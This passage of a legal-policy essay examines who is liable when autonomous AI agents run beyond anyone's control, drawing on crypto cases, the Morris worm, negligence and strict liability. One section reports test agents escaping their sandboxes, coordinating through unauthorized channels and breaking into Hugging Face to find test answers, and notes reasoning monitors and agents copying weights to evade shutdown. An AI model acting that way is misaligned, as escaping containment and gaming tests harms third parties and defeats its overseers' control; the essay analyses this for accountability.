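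A Dutch court went further than the American jury. In May 2024 it convicted Pertsev of laundering about $1.2 billion through Tornado Cash and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court attributed the program's operations to Pertsev and his colleagues, even though it ran automatically, because they had designed a tool that concealed the origin of money and had built in no effective barrier to criminal use. On this reasoning, being unable to intervene does not excuse the makers, because that inability results from their own design.

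Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him with an electronic tag so that he could prepare his case. A Dutch appeal court can reconsider the facts as well as the law, so the 2024 judgment may not settle the position in Dutch law. Still, the Dutch judges, who were assessing Pertsev's conduct, gave quite different weight to the fact that nobody could control the same immutable contracts than the Fifth Circuit did when it interpreted the word "property".

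US policy has since moved in the developers' favour. Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralized software that only automates transfers between users and gives no third party custody or control. But the department did not drop the case against Storm. A later administration could withdraw the policy, which is why the crypto industry wanted a statute.

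The Clarity Act was supposed to provide one. It would mainly have divided regulation of digital assets between the SEC, which regulates securities, and the CFTC, which regulates derivatives. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary of the House bill, says it also exempted qualifying decentralized finance activities from certain requirements. Senate drafts added the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, under which developers who could not move users' assets on their own would not count as money transmitters merely for writing, publishing or maintaining software. This would have turned something close to FinCEN's guidance into law, applied it to the criminal statute, and given developers another reason to give up control.

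The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports a vote of 49 to 50, with 60 needed, and opposition from every Democrat and four Republicans. The dispute was largely about issues other than protection for developers, so the vote is weak evidence of how Congress regards that protection. Democrats said the ethics rules were too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*. White (2026), in *Issue 110*, a newsletter critical of the industry, adds that two of the Republicans feared the bill's treatment of stablecoin rewards would draw deposits away from rural banks.

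PYMNTS's *Crypto Lost Its Clarity. Here's How Industry and Government Are Rebuilding* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC then moved ahead with digital-asset measures on their own. The SEC had published a long proposed rule before the vote and afterwards issued what it calls an "Innovation Exemption", according to White, while the CFTC sent a proposed rule to the White House without publishing its contents. White points out that a future administration can reverse such measures much more easily than a statute. Neither the SEC nor the CFTC can change the criminal law under which the jury convicted Storm, so the gap between that law and FinCEN's guidance remains.

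### Making a leaderless group pay

Someone who cannot sue a program may try to sue the group that governs it, as the CFTC did with Ooki DAO. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner had founded a company, bZeroX, whose smart contracts let customers trade with borrowed money. The CFTC said this business needed a registration it did not have. The company held keys that let it change the contracts, and in August 2021 it transferred those keys to a DAO that later took the name Ooki. Kistner told community members that the founders would be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply, because "we've given it all to the community".

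The founders had given up their control, but token holders could still change the contracts by voting. In September 2022 Bean, Kistner and the company settled with the CFTC for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO.

A plaintiff must deliver the lawsuit papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no address, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several industry groups objected that this was not proper service on anybody. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to serve Bean and Kistner as well, since they held tokens, then accepted the service. He noted that members had discussed the case in the forum, so the DAO evidently knew about it.

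Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, the court ruled that the CFTC had pleaded enough facts to show that the DAO was an unincorporated association under California law. Because of the default, the judge accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true, which makes the ruling a weaker precedent than a contested one would be. A judgment against an association also leaves open which members must pay.

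In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a private lawsuit over the same project, customers sued for negligence after a thief used a fraudulent email to obtain a developer's private key and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency. According to Fenwick, the federal court in San Diego said that holders of governance tokens could be members of a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts. The case is unusually relevant to the trading agent in the worked example because the claim was for negligence rather than for breaking financial regulations.

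*Samuels v. Lido DAO* tested the partnership theory against defendants who had money and came to court. Lido runs a staking service in which customers lock up ether to help validate Ethereum transactions and Lido keeps a percentage of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's LDO tokens on an exchange, sold them at a loss and sued, claiming the tokens were unregistered securities. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the DAO did not appear, but a related company, Dolphin CL, argued on its behalf that Lido was only software and that nobody could sue it.

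Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in November 2024. He wrote that Lido's alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people". Lido had about 70 employees, according to Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*. Samuels alleged that Lido's founders had set out to run a business and planned to share the revenue with other token holders. Chhabria found that these allegations were enough to describe a general partnership, which in California can arise without a written agreement.

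Chhabria then considered which investors Samuels had adequately described as partners. JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* reports that the venture capital firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz "easily" met the standard, because Paradigm had allegedly helped guide Lido's development and Andreessen Horowitz had called itself a participant in Lido's governance. Dragonfly, another investor, was a closer call. Chhabria dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because Samuels had alleged too little about its role. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) describes the deciding factor as whether an investor "took an active role in its management or intended to do so".

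California makes partners jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can demand the whole debt from any one of them. Goldman points out that it is unclear which token holders count as partners, since every LDO token carries a vote. If voting rights alone were enough, someone who bought a few tokens on an exchange could become liable for debts that arose before the purchase. The rule in *Lido* may be narrower than that, but Chhabria has not said exactly which holders it covers.

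Judge Chhabria ruled only that the Lido case could proceed. A lawyer quoted by DL News said the decision sets no precedent, and Chhabria acknowledged that evidence might later show the firms were not partners. Lido is also a weak example of software that nobody controls, because its staff and token holders were running a business.

The court reached the opposite result in *Risley v. Uniswap*. Uniswap is a set of smart contracts that let people trade tokens without an intermediary. Its core contracts cannot be changed, and anyone can use them to offer a new token, including a fraudulent one. Uniswap Labs runs the best-known website for reaching the contracts. The company can hide a token on that site but cannot remove it from the contracts. Buyers who lost money on scam tokens sued the company, its chief executive Hayden Adams and several of its investors, including Paradigm and Andreessen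 Horowitz.

Judge Failla, who also had Storm's case, dismissed the token buyers' claims under federal securities law in her first opinion in *Risley v. Uniswap*, in 2023. She wrote that the people who issued the tokens were "basically unknown and unknowable", which left the buyers with "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant". She compared the buyers' theory to holding the developer of a self-driving car liable because somebody else used the car to rob a bank.

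Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses Scam Token State Law Claims Against Creators* explains that the appeal court agreed with Failla about the federal claims but told her to consider the state-law claims. The buyers then argued that Uniswap had assisted the fraud, broken consumer protection laws and unjustly enriched itself. On 2 March 2026, Failla dismissed these claims too and barred the buyers from filing them again. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) says that the decision ended the litigation, and that running a neutral marketplace that never holds customers' assets was not "substantial assistance" to fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026) adds that the complaint did not connect Uniswap's own acts closely enough with the buyers' losses.

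The different outcomes in *Lido* and *Risley* can be reconciled because the claims were different. Samuels blamed Lido for selling its own tokens, whereas the buyers in *Risley* blamed Uniswap for frauds that strangers had committed with its software. Uniswap was protected because other people had done the wrong, even though nobody could find them, and not simply because it was decentralized.

### An agent that holds its own keys

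None of these cases involved an AI agent, so applying them to agents requires inference. *Van Loon* is weaker support for a deployer who has put an agent beyond everyone's control than it first appears, because the contracts in that case were unlike an agent's money. Anyone could use the pools and nobody could keep others out, whereas the holder of a private key can keep others from using the money it controls. The $30,000 in the trading agent's wallet is therefore something a person can own, even if it is hard to say who owns it once the deployer has given up the key. A court could quite easily hold that the money is property but that the agent's immutable rules are not.

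Willett's vending machine had an owner who could unplug it, and any server an agent rents also has an owner who can unplug it. An agent whose model runs on a single machine therefore looks more like the vending machine than like an immutable contract. The comparison is less useful when the agent has copies on many machines, or when nobody knows which machine it is using.

The court's reasoning about contracts and services would also be hard to apply to an agent. Nobody stood behind the pools to accept an offer, but an agent can negotiate, accept or propose different terms, and it can do so without waiting for a user to act. A judge might therefore conclude that the agent was making agreements on its deployer's behalf. On the other hand, a running agent involves no more human effort than a running mixer. If "service" requires human effort, a highly capable agent that works for thousands of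 customers provides no service of its own. That result is strange enough to raise doubt that other courts will adopt the definition.

The money-transmitter cases matter to a deployer only if the agent handles other people's money. The agent in the worked example trades with its own funds, so under FinCEN's approach it looks like a user. If it accepted deposits from customers and sent them elsewhere, FinCEN's 2019 statement about decentralized applications suggests that whoever owned or operated it could count as a money transmitter. A deployer who had given up the key could argue that he no longer owned or operated it. The $250 he receives every day would weaken that argument, as would any continuing work on the agent's website or software. Storm's conviction suggests that prosecutors will look for this kind of activity.

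*Risley* probably offers less protection than developers might hope. Failla compared the software to a car that someone else uses to commit a crime. If the trading agent causes a $10 million loss through its own decisions, no third party has misused it, and a better comparison is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. A developer could still rely on *Risley* if a customer deliberately used the agent to defraud people.

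Under the partnership cases, victims could recover more if several people launched an agent together. Suppose five people, each worth $200,000, deploy the trading agent, vote on its strategy and share its surplus. If a court treated them as partners, the victims could pursue up to $1 million, or 10 per cent of their loss, instead of the 2 per cent available from one deployer. The agent could not be a partner, since the law does not recognise it as a person. The theory would not help victims recover more from a deployer who acted alone.

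In case (a) of the worked example, nothing in *Van Loon* prevents a court from hearing a claim against the known deployer. The same is true in case (b), but *Ooki* shows how little a judgment may achieve when the defendant does not appear. In case (c), the deployer is anonymous, so, much as in *Risley*, the victims can prove their loss but cannot name the person who caused it. In case (d), the developer never chose to release the agent, so rulings about people who deliberately gave up control offer little guidance. FinCEN's distinction between writing software and operating it might exempt the developer from registering as a money transmitter, but it would not be a defense to a claim that careless security had let the agent escape.

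None of these courts had to stop an immutable program. The order in *Ooki* covered a website, and the DAO's members could still vote to change the contracts. A judge who issued the same order against the trading agent would need to address it to someone who controls a machine, account or token that the agent uses.

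## Fault in releasing an agent, abandoning it or letting it escape

A victim of the trading agent would probably first claim that somebody had been careless. The obvious defence is that nobody could have stopped the agent when it did the damage.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this defence its best-known form in 2004, when he described the responsibility gap in a paper on machines that learn from experience. Applied to an unstoppable agent, his argument goes like this:

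1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When the agent caused the harm, nobody controlled it and nobody could have foreseen what it would do.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame.

The second premise is about the moment of harm, but the first does not specify a time. The conclusion follows only if the first premise also means control at that moment, which would make it false. A man who gets drunk, drives and passes out at the wheel has no control over the car when it hits someone. He is still to blame, because he had control when he decided to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. For an unstoppable agent, they would trace the blame to the decision to release something that nobody could recall.

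The case for blaming the deployer depends mainly on what he could have foreseen, because the agent chooses its own trades. Nobody excuses an archer for being unable to recall his arrow, but an arrow goes roughly where he aims it.

Manuel Vargas argued in 2005 that the main difficulty for tracing is foresight, since people often cannot tell, when they make the earlier choice, what it will lead to. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that people only need to be able to foresee the general kind of outcome. This seems right, but the kind should be specific enough to suggest a precaution, since "something may go wrong" is true of every product. Anyone who gives software money and access to a market can foresee large trading losses, and can see that a way to halt trading would limit them. If the same software had blackmailed a stranger, its deployer would have a better excuse.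 An agent's unpredictability also gives its deployer more reason to keep a way to stop it.

Another objection is that too many people contributed. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. One company may have trained the agent's model, strangers may have written its software, and others may rent it machines or buy its tokens. Thompson's answer was to judge each person by what they contributed and what they knew. By that standard, someone who rents out a machine and cannot see what it is running has done little wrong. The person who decided that the agent should have no stop function made a separate choice, and is no less responsible for it because others contributed to the agent.

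These replies still leave some harms for which nobody is to blame. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals should take responsibility for some of these harms because their work ties them morally to what their systems do. Similarly, a parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for it without having done anything wrong. Goetze's proposal can lead to an explanation, an apology and repairs, but it relies on somebody coming forward, and an anonymous deployer who collects $250 a day has little reason to do so.

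### Whether anyone is left to address

Hu and Rong (2026) argue in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that the usual debate takes for granted that some human is present and asks only whether she meets the conditions for blame. They describe two ways this assumption can fail. In an "accountability gap", there is no identifiable person to address a rule to. In an "incapacitation gap", that person is known but cannot change the running system. They argue that either gap defeats any policy that works by telling people what to do, including punishment and pre-launch licences and tests. Their main example of the second gap is Tornado Cash, which kept running after Pertsev's conviction.

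This argument is convincing about stopping an agent but much less convincing about blame. In case (c) of the worked example, the victims do not know who launched the agent, but a person did launch it and may be to blame. Even an agent that copies itself usually descends from one that somebody started.

Hu and Rong also underrate deterrence. They cite Tornado Cash's continued operation as evidence that the threat of prison failed, but the threat was aimed at developers rather than the code. It may have discouraged other developers from releasing similar software, and the program's survival doesn't show whether it did. A rule against releasing an unstoppable agent would apply to the deployer before release, when he could still comply and no incapacitation gap existed. It would do little to deter a deployer who expected to stay anonymous.

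Hu and Rong would prefer to build limits into the technical systems that agents run on. But somebody would still have to persuade or compel the people who design and operate those systems to add the limits. Hu and Rong acknowledge this, describing their proposal as a shift "upstream" to the people who build the infrastructure.

### The worm that its author could not recall

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered the case of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote it to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. According to the court, he wanted the worm to spread without disrupting anyone's work, so he had it ask each machine whether it already held a copy. He worried that other programmers would stop the worm by making their machines falsely answer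 yes, so he made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

On 2 November 1988, Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. He had badly underestimated how often it would query each machine, and the one-in-seven rule produced so many copies that computers around the country crashed. That rule, which he had added to make the worm hard to kill, caused much of the harm. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site from $200 to more than $53,000.

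A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit held that the law required intent only for the unauthorized access, so neither his miscalculation nor his inability to call the worm back was a defence.

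*Morris* is less useful against the deployer of a trading agent. Morris designed his worm to break into computers, but the deployer never meant to enter anyone's system. Losing other people's money in a market is also not unauthorized access. Congress has since rewritten the provision, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite a current clause covering a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. In August 2026 they wrote that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

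### The Hand formula

Negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, does not require intent. A well-known way to decide what care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

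**B < P × L**

When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. In the worked example, a monitored stop function costs $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 5 per cent to 1 per cent:

**$50,000 < 0.04 × $10,000,000 = $400,000**

On these figures, releasing the agent without the stop function is negligent. The benefit is eight times the cost, so the release would still be negligent if the function reduced the risk by just over half a percentage point. It would also be negligent if a court left out the money that passed to other traders and counted only society's net loss, as long as that loss exceeded $1.25 million.

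No real court would have figures this precise, because agents that nobody can stop have hardly any accident record. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault under current law. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all four are still forming.

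The victims would also have to prove that the deployer owed them a duty of care. This could be their hardest task, because courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence to strangers whose only loss is financial. Customers who entrust tokens to a project, as in *Sarcuni*, have a stronger argument that they were owed a duty than people who only traded against the agent.

Next, the victims must show that the missing precaution caused the loss. The stop function would prevent four out of five such losses, so there is an 80 per cent chance that it would have prevented this one. Civil courts usually require only a probability above 50 per cent. The victims must also show that the loss was of a foreseeable kind and prove its amount.

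Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior, another law professor quoted by Axios, gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. The inference is weaker for a trading agent, because careful traders lose money too. Victims would do better to argue that the agent had no stop function, which they can prove from its published code without explaining why it made any particular trade.

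### Release, abandonment and escape

An agent can end up beyond control because someone released it that way, someone stopped looking after it, or it escaped. The careless decision comes at a different time in each case.

| | Deliberate release | Abandonment | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision open to criticism | Launching the agent with no way to stop it | Ceasing to watch the agent or maintain the means of stopping it | Weak containment, testing or monitoring |
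| Last chance to act | Just before launch | Until control lapses | Before the escape, and sometimes during it |
| What the person probably knew | That nobody could recall the agent | That nobody would be watching it | Perhaps only that an escape was possible |
| Likely defendant | The deployer | The deployer, or whoever took the agent over | The developer |

Deliberate release is the easiest kind of fault to prove, because the deployer has often advertised that nobody can stop the agent. It may also become more common. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes encounters with people, some well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some regard this as performance art, and others are convinced computation can never be unsafe.

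*Carroll Towing* is a closer match for abandonment. Mooring the barge was reasonable, and the fault lay in leaving it unattended. Similarly, a deployer might launch the trading agent with a monitored stop function, then cancel the monitoring a year later to save $50,000. That decision fails the Hand formula by the same margin as releasing the agent without the function. An agent whose deployer has died poses a different problem, because the deployer did not decide to leave it unattended.

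Giving up control may not end a person's duties. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the original conduct was blameless. The rule does not cover financial losses. If courts extended it to them, a deployer who could no longer stop an agent would still have to warn exchanges and help investigators find its servers. Morris tried to give a similar warning, but anonymously and too late.

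### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented escape happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got onto the internet, worked together through unauthorized channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly trying to find answers to the test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

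Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI writes that one of its own security alerts on 19 July led it to the cause the next day, and that it then told Hugging Face. Citing California's complaint, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The order could matter in court as evidence of how well OpenAI was monitoring its own tests.

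OpenAI could still switch the agents off. Their weights, the files of numbers that make up an AI model, never left the company's computers, and OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the main model involved. Hyperdimensional notes that somebody could have shut the agents down as a last resort, because they did not try to copy their weights or find computing power elsewhere. Case (d) of the worked example assumes that an agent has done so.

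OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility in the ordinary sense, writing that the incident "should never have occurred". Its account also contains much of what a claimant would need. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what that meant, and testing resumed. This is a version of the many-hands problem within a single company, though a court would probably be unsympathetic, since a company can organise how warnings are passed on.

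OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which it used on many other systems but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence of both carelessness and causation, but it does not prove that the version available in July would have worked as well, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

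There were also warnings from outside. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points out that the May 2026 paper introducing the test had already described agents attacking weaknesses other than the assigned ones. One model achieved 90 of its 210 successes this way. Attacking an unassigned weakness is very different from breaking into another company, but the paper's results make it harder to believe that nobody could have expected trouble. Calo told AFP, in a report published by eNCA as *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, that foreseeability should be easier to prove in later cases "now that it's begun to happen".

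Hugging Face did not blame OpenAI in public. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). eNCA reports that he later said Hugging Face would not take legal action "at this time" and asked lawmakers to consider a legal framework for this kind of risk.

Others were quicker to act:

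- On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand from 15 states, which said OpenAI had run the model without reasonable controls or oversight.
- The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. Delaware has since served one too, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
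- In late September, a public-interest law group sued in California. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports its claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, quotes the group as saying that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the case has no merit.
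- On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well.

California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, which the state says broke its Unfair Competition Law. Stanciuc reports that Bonta wants a court order to end the harm, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state had singled out the company over a problem other major AI firms share. This argument is a weak defence to a negligence claim, since a whole industry can be careless, but it could influence what a court considers normal practice.

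A criminal case looks harder. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly call it reckless to disable safeguards on a model built to exploit software while leaving it connected to the outside world. Calo doubts that such a prosecution would succeed. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya identifies a possible gap in a British computer-crime statute from 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

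All of these claims are easier to pursue because there is an identifiable company to hold responsible. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* notes that it still took ten days to establish whose agents they were, and predicts that a future agent will not come from a major AI company. The order California wants would also be useful only because OpenAI still controls its models. A court could order the developer in case (d) to pay damages and improve its security in future, but it could not get the escaped agent back.

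### The incentive to give up control

If liability falls on whoever can control an agent now, the easiest way to avoid it is to give up control. Lawyers for crypto projects can find some support for this in *Van Loon*, which protected the contracts that nobody could change, and in Storm's prosecution, which focused on the parts he still ran. Kistner's message to Ooki's members used much the same reasoning.

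The table gives the deployer's expected yearly result in the worked example, starting from the $91,250 surplus. A deployer who owns $200,000 cannot lose more than that, however large the award.

| Rule | Keeps the stop function | Gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever can stop the agent pays for its harm | $39,250 | $91,250 |
| Giving up control is itself the breach | $41,250 | $81,250 |
| The same rule, if the deployer could pay the full $10 million | $41,250 | A loss of $408,750 |

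Under the first rule, the deployer gains $52,000 a year by giving up the stop function, and victims face five times the risk. Treating the surrender of control as the breach corrects the legal mistake, because the court then judges what the deployer did when he still had a choice. But he would still be $40,000 better off without the stop function because he has so little to lose, so the rule works properly only on deployers who can pay damages.

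Giving up control of an agent is also not always careless. The thief in *Sarcuni* could not have stolen anything with the developer's key if the key had carried no power over the contracts. Users may also reasonably fear that a developer who can change the software will cheat them. A court could use the Hand formula to compare the risks of keeping control with those of giving it up. For example, a pause function that cannot move money would avoid much of the risk of theft while still letting someone halt the agent.

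A criminal offence of reckless release, like the one Mishcon de Reya raises, would have more effect on people with few assets, because they can go to prison even if they can't pay damages. But prosecutors would have to prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction would not compensate the victims. A loosely drafted offence could also catch people who publish ordinary open-source software.

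Courts can also be sceptical when someone says he has made himself unable to obey. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple accused of fraud had moved money into a trust in the Cook Islands and said they could not bring it back. The Ninth Circuit upheld a contempt finding against them, noting that they had kept powers over the trust and that people who use such arrangements face an especially heavy burden in proving that they cannot comply. It did not decide whether a genuine inability would have excused them if they had created it themselves. A deployer who claims to have locked himself out of an enclave could expect similar suspicion, but if the claim is true, jailing him will not stop the agent.

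Lawmakers could avoid most of these arguments about control by making whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it does, whether or not they were at fault. Victims would no longer have to prove that giving up control was careless, but they would still have to find a deployer with enough money to pay.

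## Strict liability for whoever deploys the agent

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not he took care. The trading agent's victims would have to prove that it caused their loss and that the defendant deployed it, but not what he should have done instead. This suits an agent that nobody can stop, because the deployer could no longer prevent the loss when it occurred, and a negligence trial would have to reconstruct what he knew and could have foreseen much earlier.

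*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can usually allocate responsibility for an AI system if its user controls it closely or its developer can foresee the harm, but that agents reduce both the user's control and the developer's foresight. Strict liability depends much less on either. If a legislature imposed it for launching an agent rather than for controlling one, the deployer would also gain no legal protection by giving up control.

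Strict liability also helps victims when evidence is missing, which may happen when an agent runs inside an enclave and leaves no records that anyone else can read. *Acting with AI* (2026) favors deciding most cases by examining how the person and the AI system worked together, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no evidence of that interaction exists.

### Reservoirs, tigers and explosives

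Courts imposed strict liability for dangerous things long before computers existed. In the 1860s, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired contractors to build a reservoir for their mill in Lancashire. The contractors worked carelessly, and the water escaped and flooded a neighbouring mine run by Thomas Fletcher, causing £937 of damage. The mill owners had not been careless themselves, but in 1868 the House of Lords held them liable. Under the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does, provided his use of the land was "non-natural".

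English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Cambridge Water* (1993), the House of Lords added that the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of damage that occurred. In *Transco* (2003), it refused to apply the rule to a leaking water pipe, because supplying water to a building is an ordinary use of land. The rule also protects only people with an interest in land. The High Court of Australia abolished the rule in 1994, and the law of negligence now covers such cases there.

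An agent that escapes from a developer's test environment resembles the reservoir in some ways. The trading agent resembles it much less, because the deployer released it on purpose, it runs on other people's machines, and it causes financial loss rather than damage to land. A court would have to extend the rule a long way to cover the trading agent.

UK law has a modern relative of *Rylands* in its strict-liability offences for chemicals that get into water or air. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers, by analogy, offences for developers whose agents escape their control and threaten society as a whole. Prosecutors would not have to prove carelessness. But a fine goes to the state, so victims would still need a civil claim.

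More usefully, the law on animals treats tigers and dogs differently. A person who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls someone, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional common law, a dog's keeper was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular dog was dangerous. If courts treated agents like dogs, a deployer might escape strict liability for the first serious loss, which could be $10 million in the case of the trading agent. Treating agents like tigers would avoid this, but a judge would first have to decide that they are dangerous as a class.

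Britain's Animals Act 1971 also provides that someone who loses or gives up an animal remains its keeper until another person becomes its keeper. A statute on agents could copy this provision, so that a deployer who gave up his key would stay liable until an identifiable person took the agent over.

In the United States, the nearest model is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies it to activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

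The first condition is a problem for the trading agent's victims, because they suffered no physical harm. Even if a court overlooked that, the outcome could depend on how it described the activity. If the activity is running a trading agent, a monitored stop function removes four-fifths of the risk, which suggests that negligence law is adequate. If the activity is running an agent that nobody can stop, the 5 per cent risk remains however carefully the deployer wrote the software. The victims would argue for the second description.

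Unstoppable agents would meet the second condition today because they are rare. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts that courts should require an activity to be dangerous but argues that they should not also require it to be rare. Strict liability reduces accidents whether an activity is rare or common, and a dangerous activity does more harm when more people take part. If unstoppable agents became common, the rarity requirement would remove strict liability as the risk grew.

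The *Restatement* also excludes people harmed because they approached the dangerous activity to gain something from it. A trader who dealt with the agent hoping to profit might be excluded. Someone whose savings were in a fund that collapsed as a result would have a better argument for strict liability.

Employers' liability is a different model, under which an employer pays for an employee's wrongs without being at fault. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2020 article by Anat Lior that applies this idea to AI. Mackey, in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, objects that the doctrine requires the wrong to be committed by a human employee, which an autonomous agent is not. This area of law also requires control. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a deployer who keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably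 has enough control, but a deployer who gave up that power could argue that he lacks it.

### Why a careful deployer may still do too much harm

The economic case for strict liability comes largely from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated two decisions: how much care to take when doing something, and how much of it to do. If care costs *x*, the probability of an accident at that level of care is *p(x)* and the harm is *h*, the total cost to society is

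**x + p(x) × h**

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both his precautions and the harm he causes, so he has a reason to choose the level of care that minimizes the total. Negligence leads him to the same level if courts set the standard correctly, because he must pay for the harm if he falls below it. But under negligence, an injurer who has taken that care pays nothing for the remaining accidents, so he may carry on with an activity that does more harm than good.

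The worked example shows the difference. Suppose the deployer can pay any award in full and keeps the monitored stop function.

| Item | Per year |
|---|---|
| Surplus from the agent | $91,250 |
| Cost of the stop function | −$50,000 |
| Deployer's result under negligence | $41,250 |
| Expected loss that remains (1 per cent of $10 million) | −$100,000 |
| Deployer's result under strict liability | −$58,750 |

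Under negligence, the deployer runs the agent and gains $41,250 a year, while other people bear an expected loss of $100,000. Under strict liability, he would expect to lose $58,750, so he would not launch it. He would expect to lose even more if he launched it without the stop function.

This version of the argument assumes that society loses the whole $10 million, although much of it goes to other traders. With the stop function, the agent is worth running if society's net loss from the accident is below $4.125 million, since 1 per cent of that is $41,250. If the net loss is below that threshold, making the deployer pay the full $10 million would prevent a worthwhile activity. The threshold would be lower if some of the agent's ordinary profits also came at other traders' expense.

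Under strict liability, a trader who expects full compensation has less reason to limit his dealings with agents. A court can reduce his award if he was careless, but it cannot easily judge whether he traded too much. Shavell's comparison therefore supports strict liability most strongly when victims can do little to protect themselves.

### What happens when the deployer cannot pay

Someone is judgment-proof if he is too poor, too well hidden or too far away for a court to make him pay. The deployer in the worked example cannot lose more than his $200,000, so under strict liability he will try to minimise

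**cost of care + probability × min(loss, wealth)**

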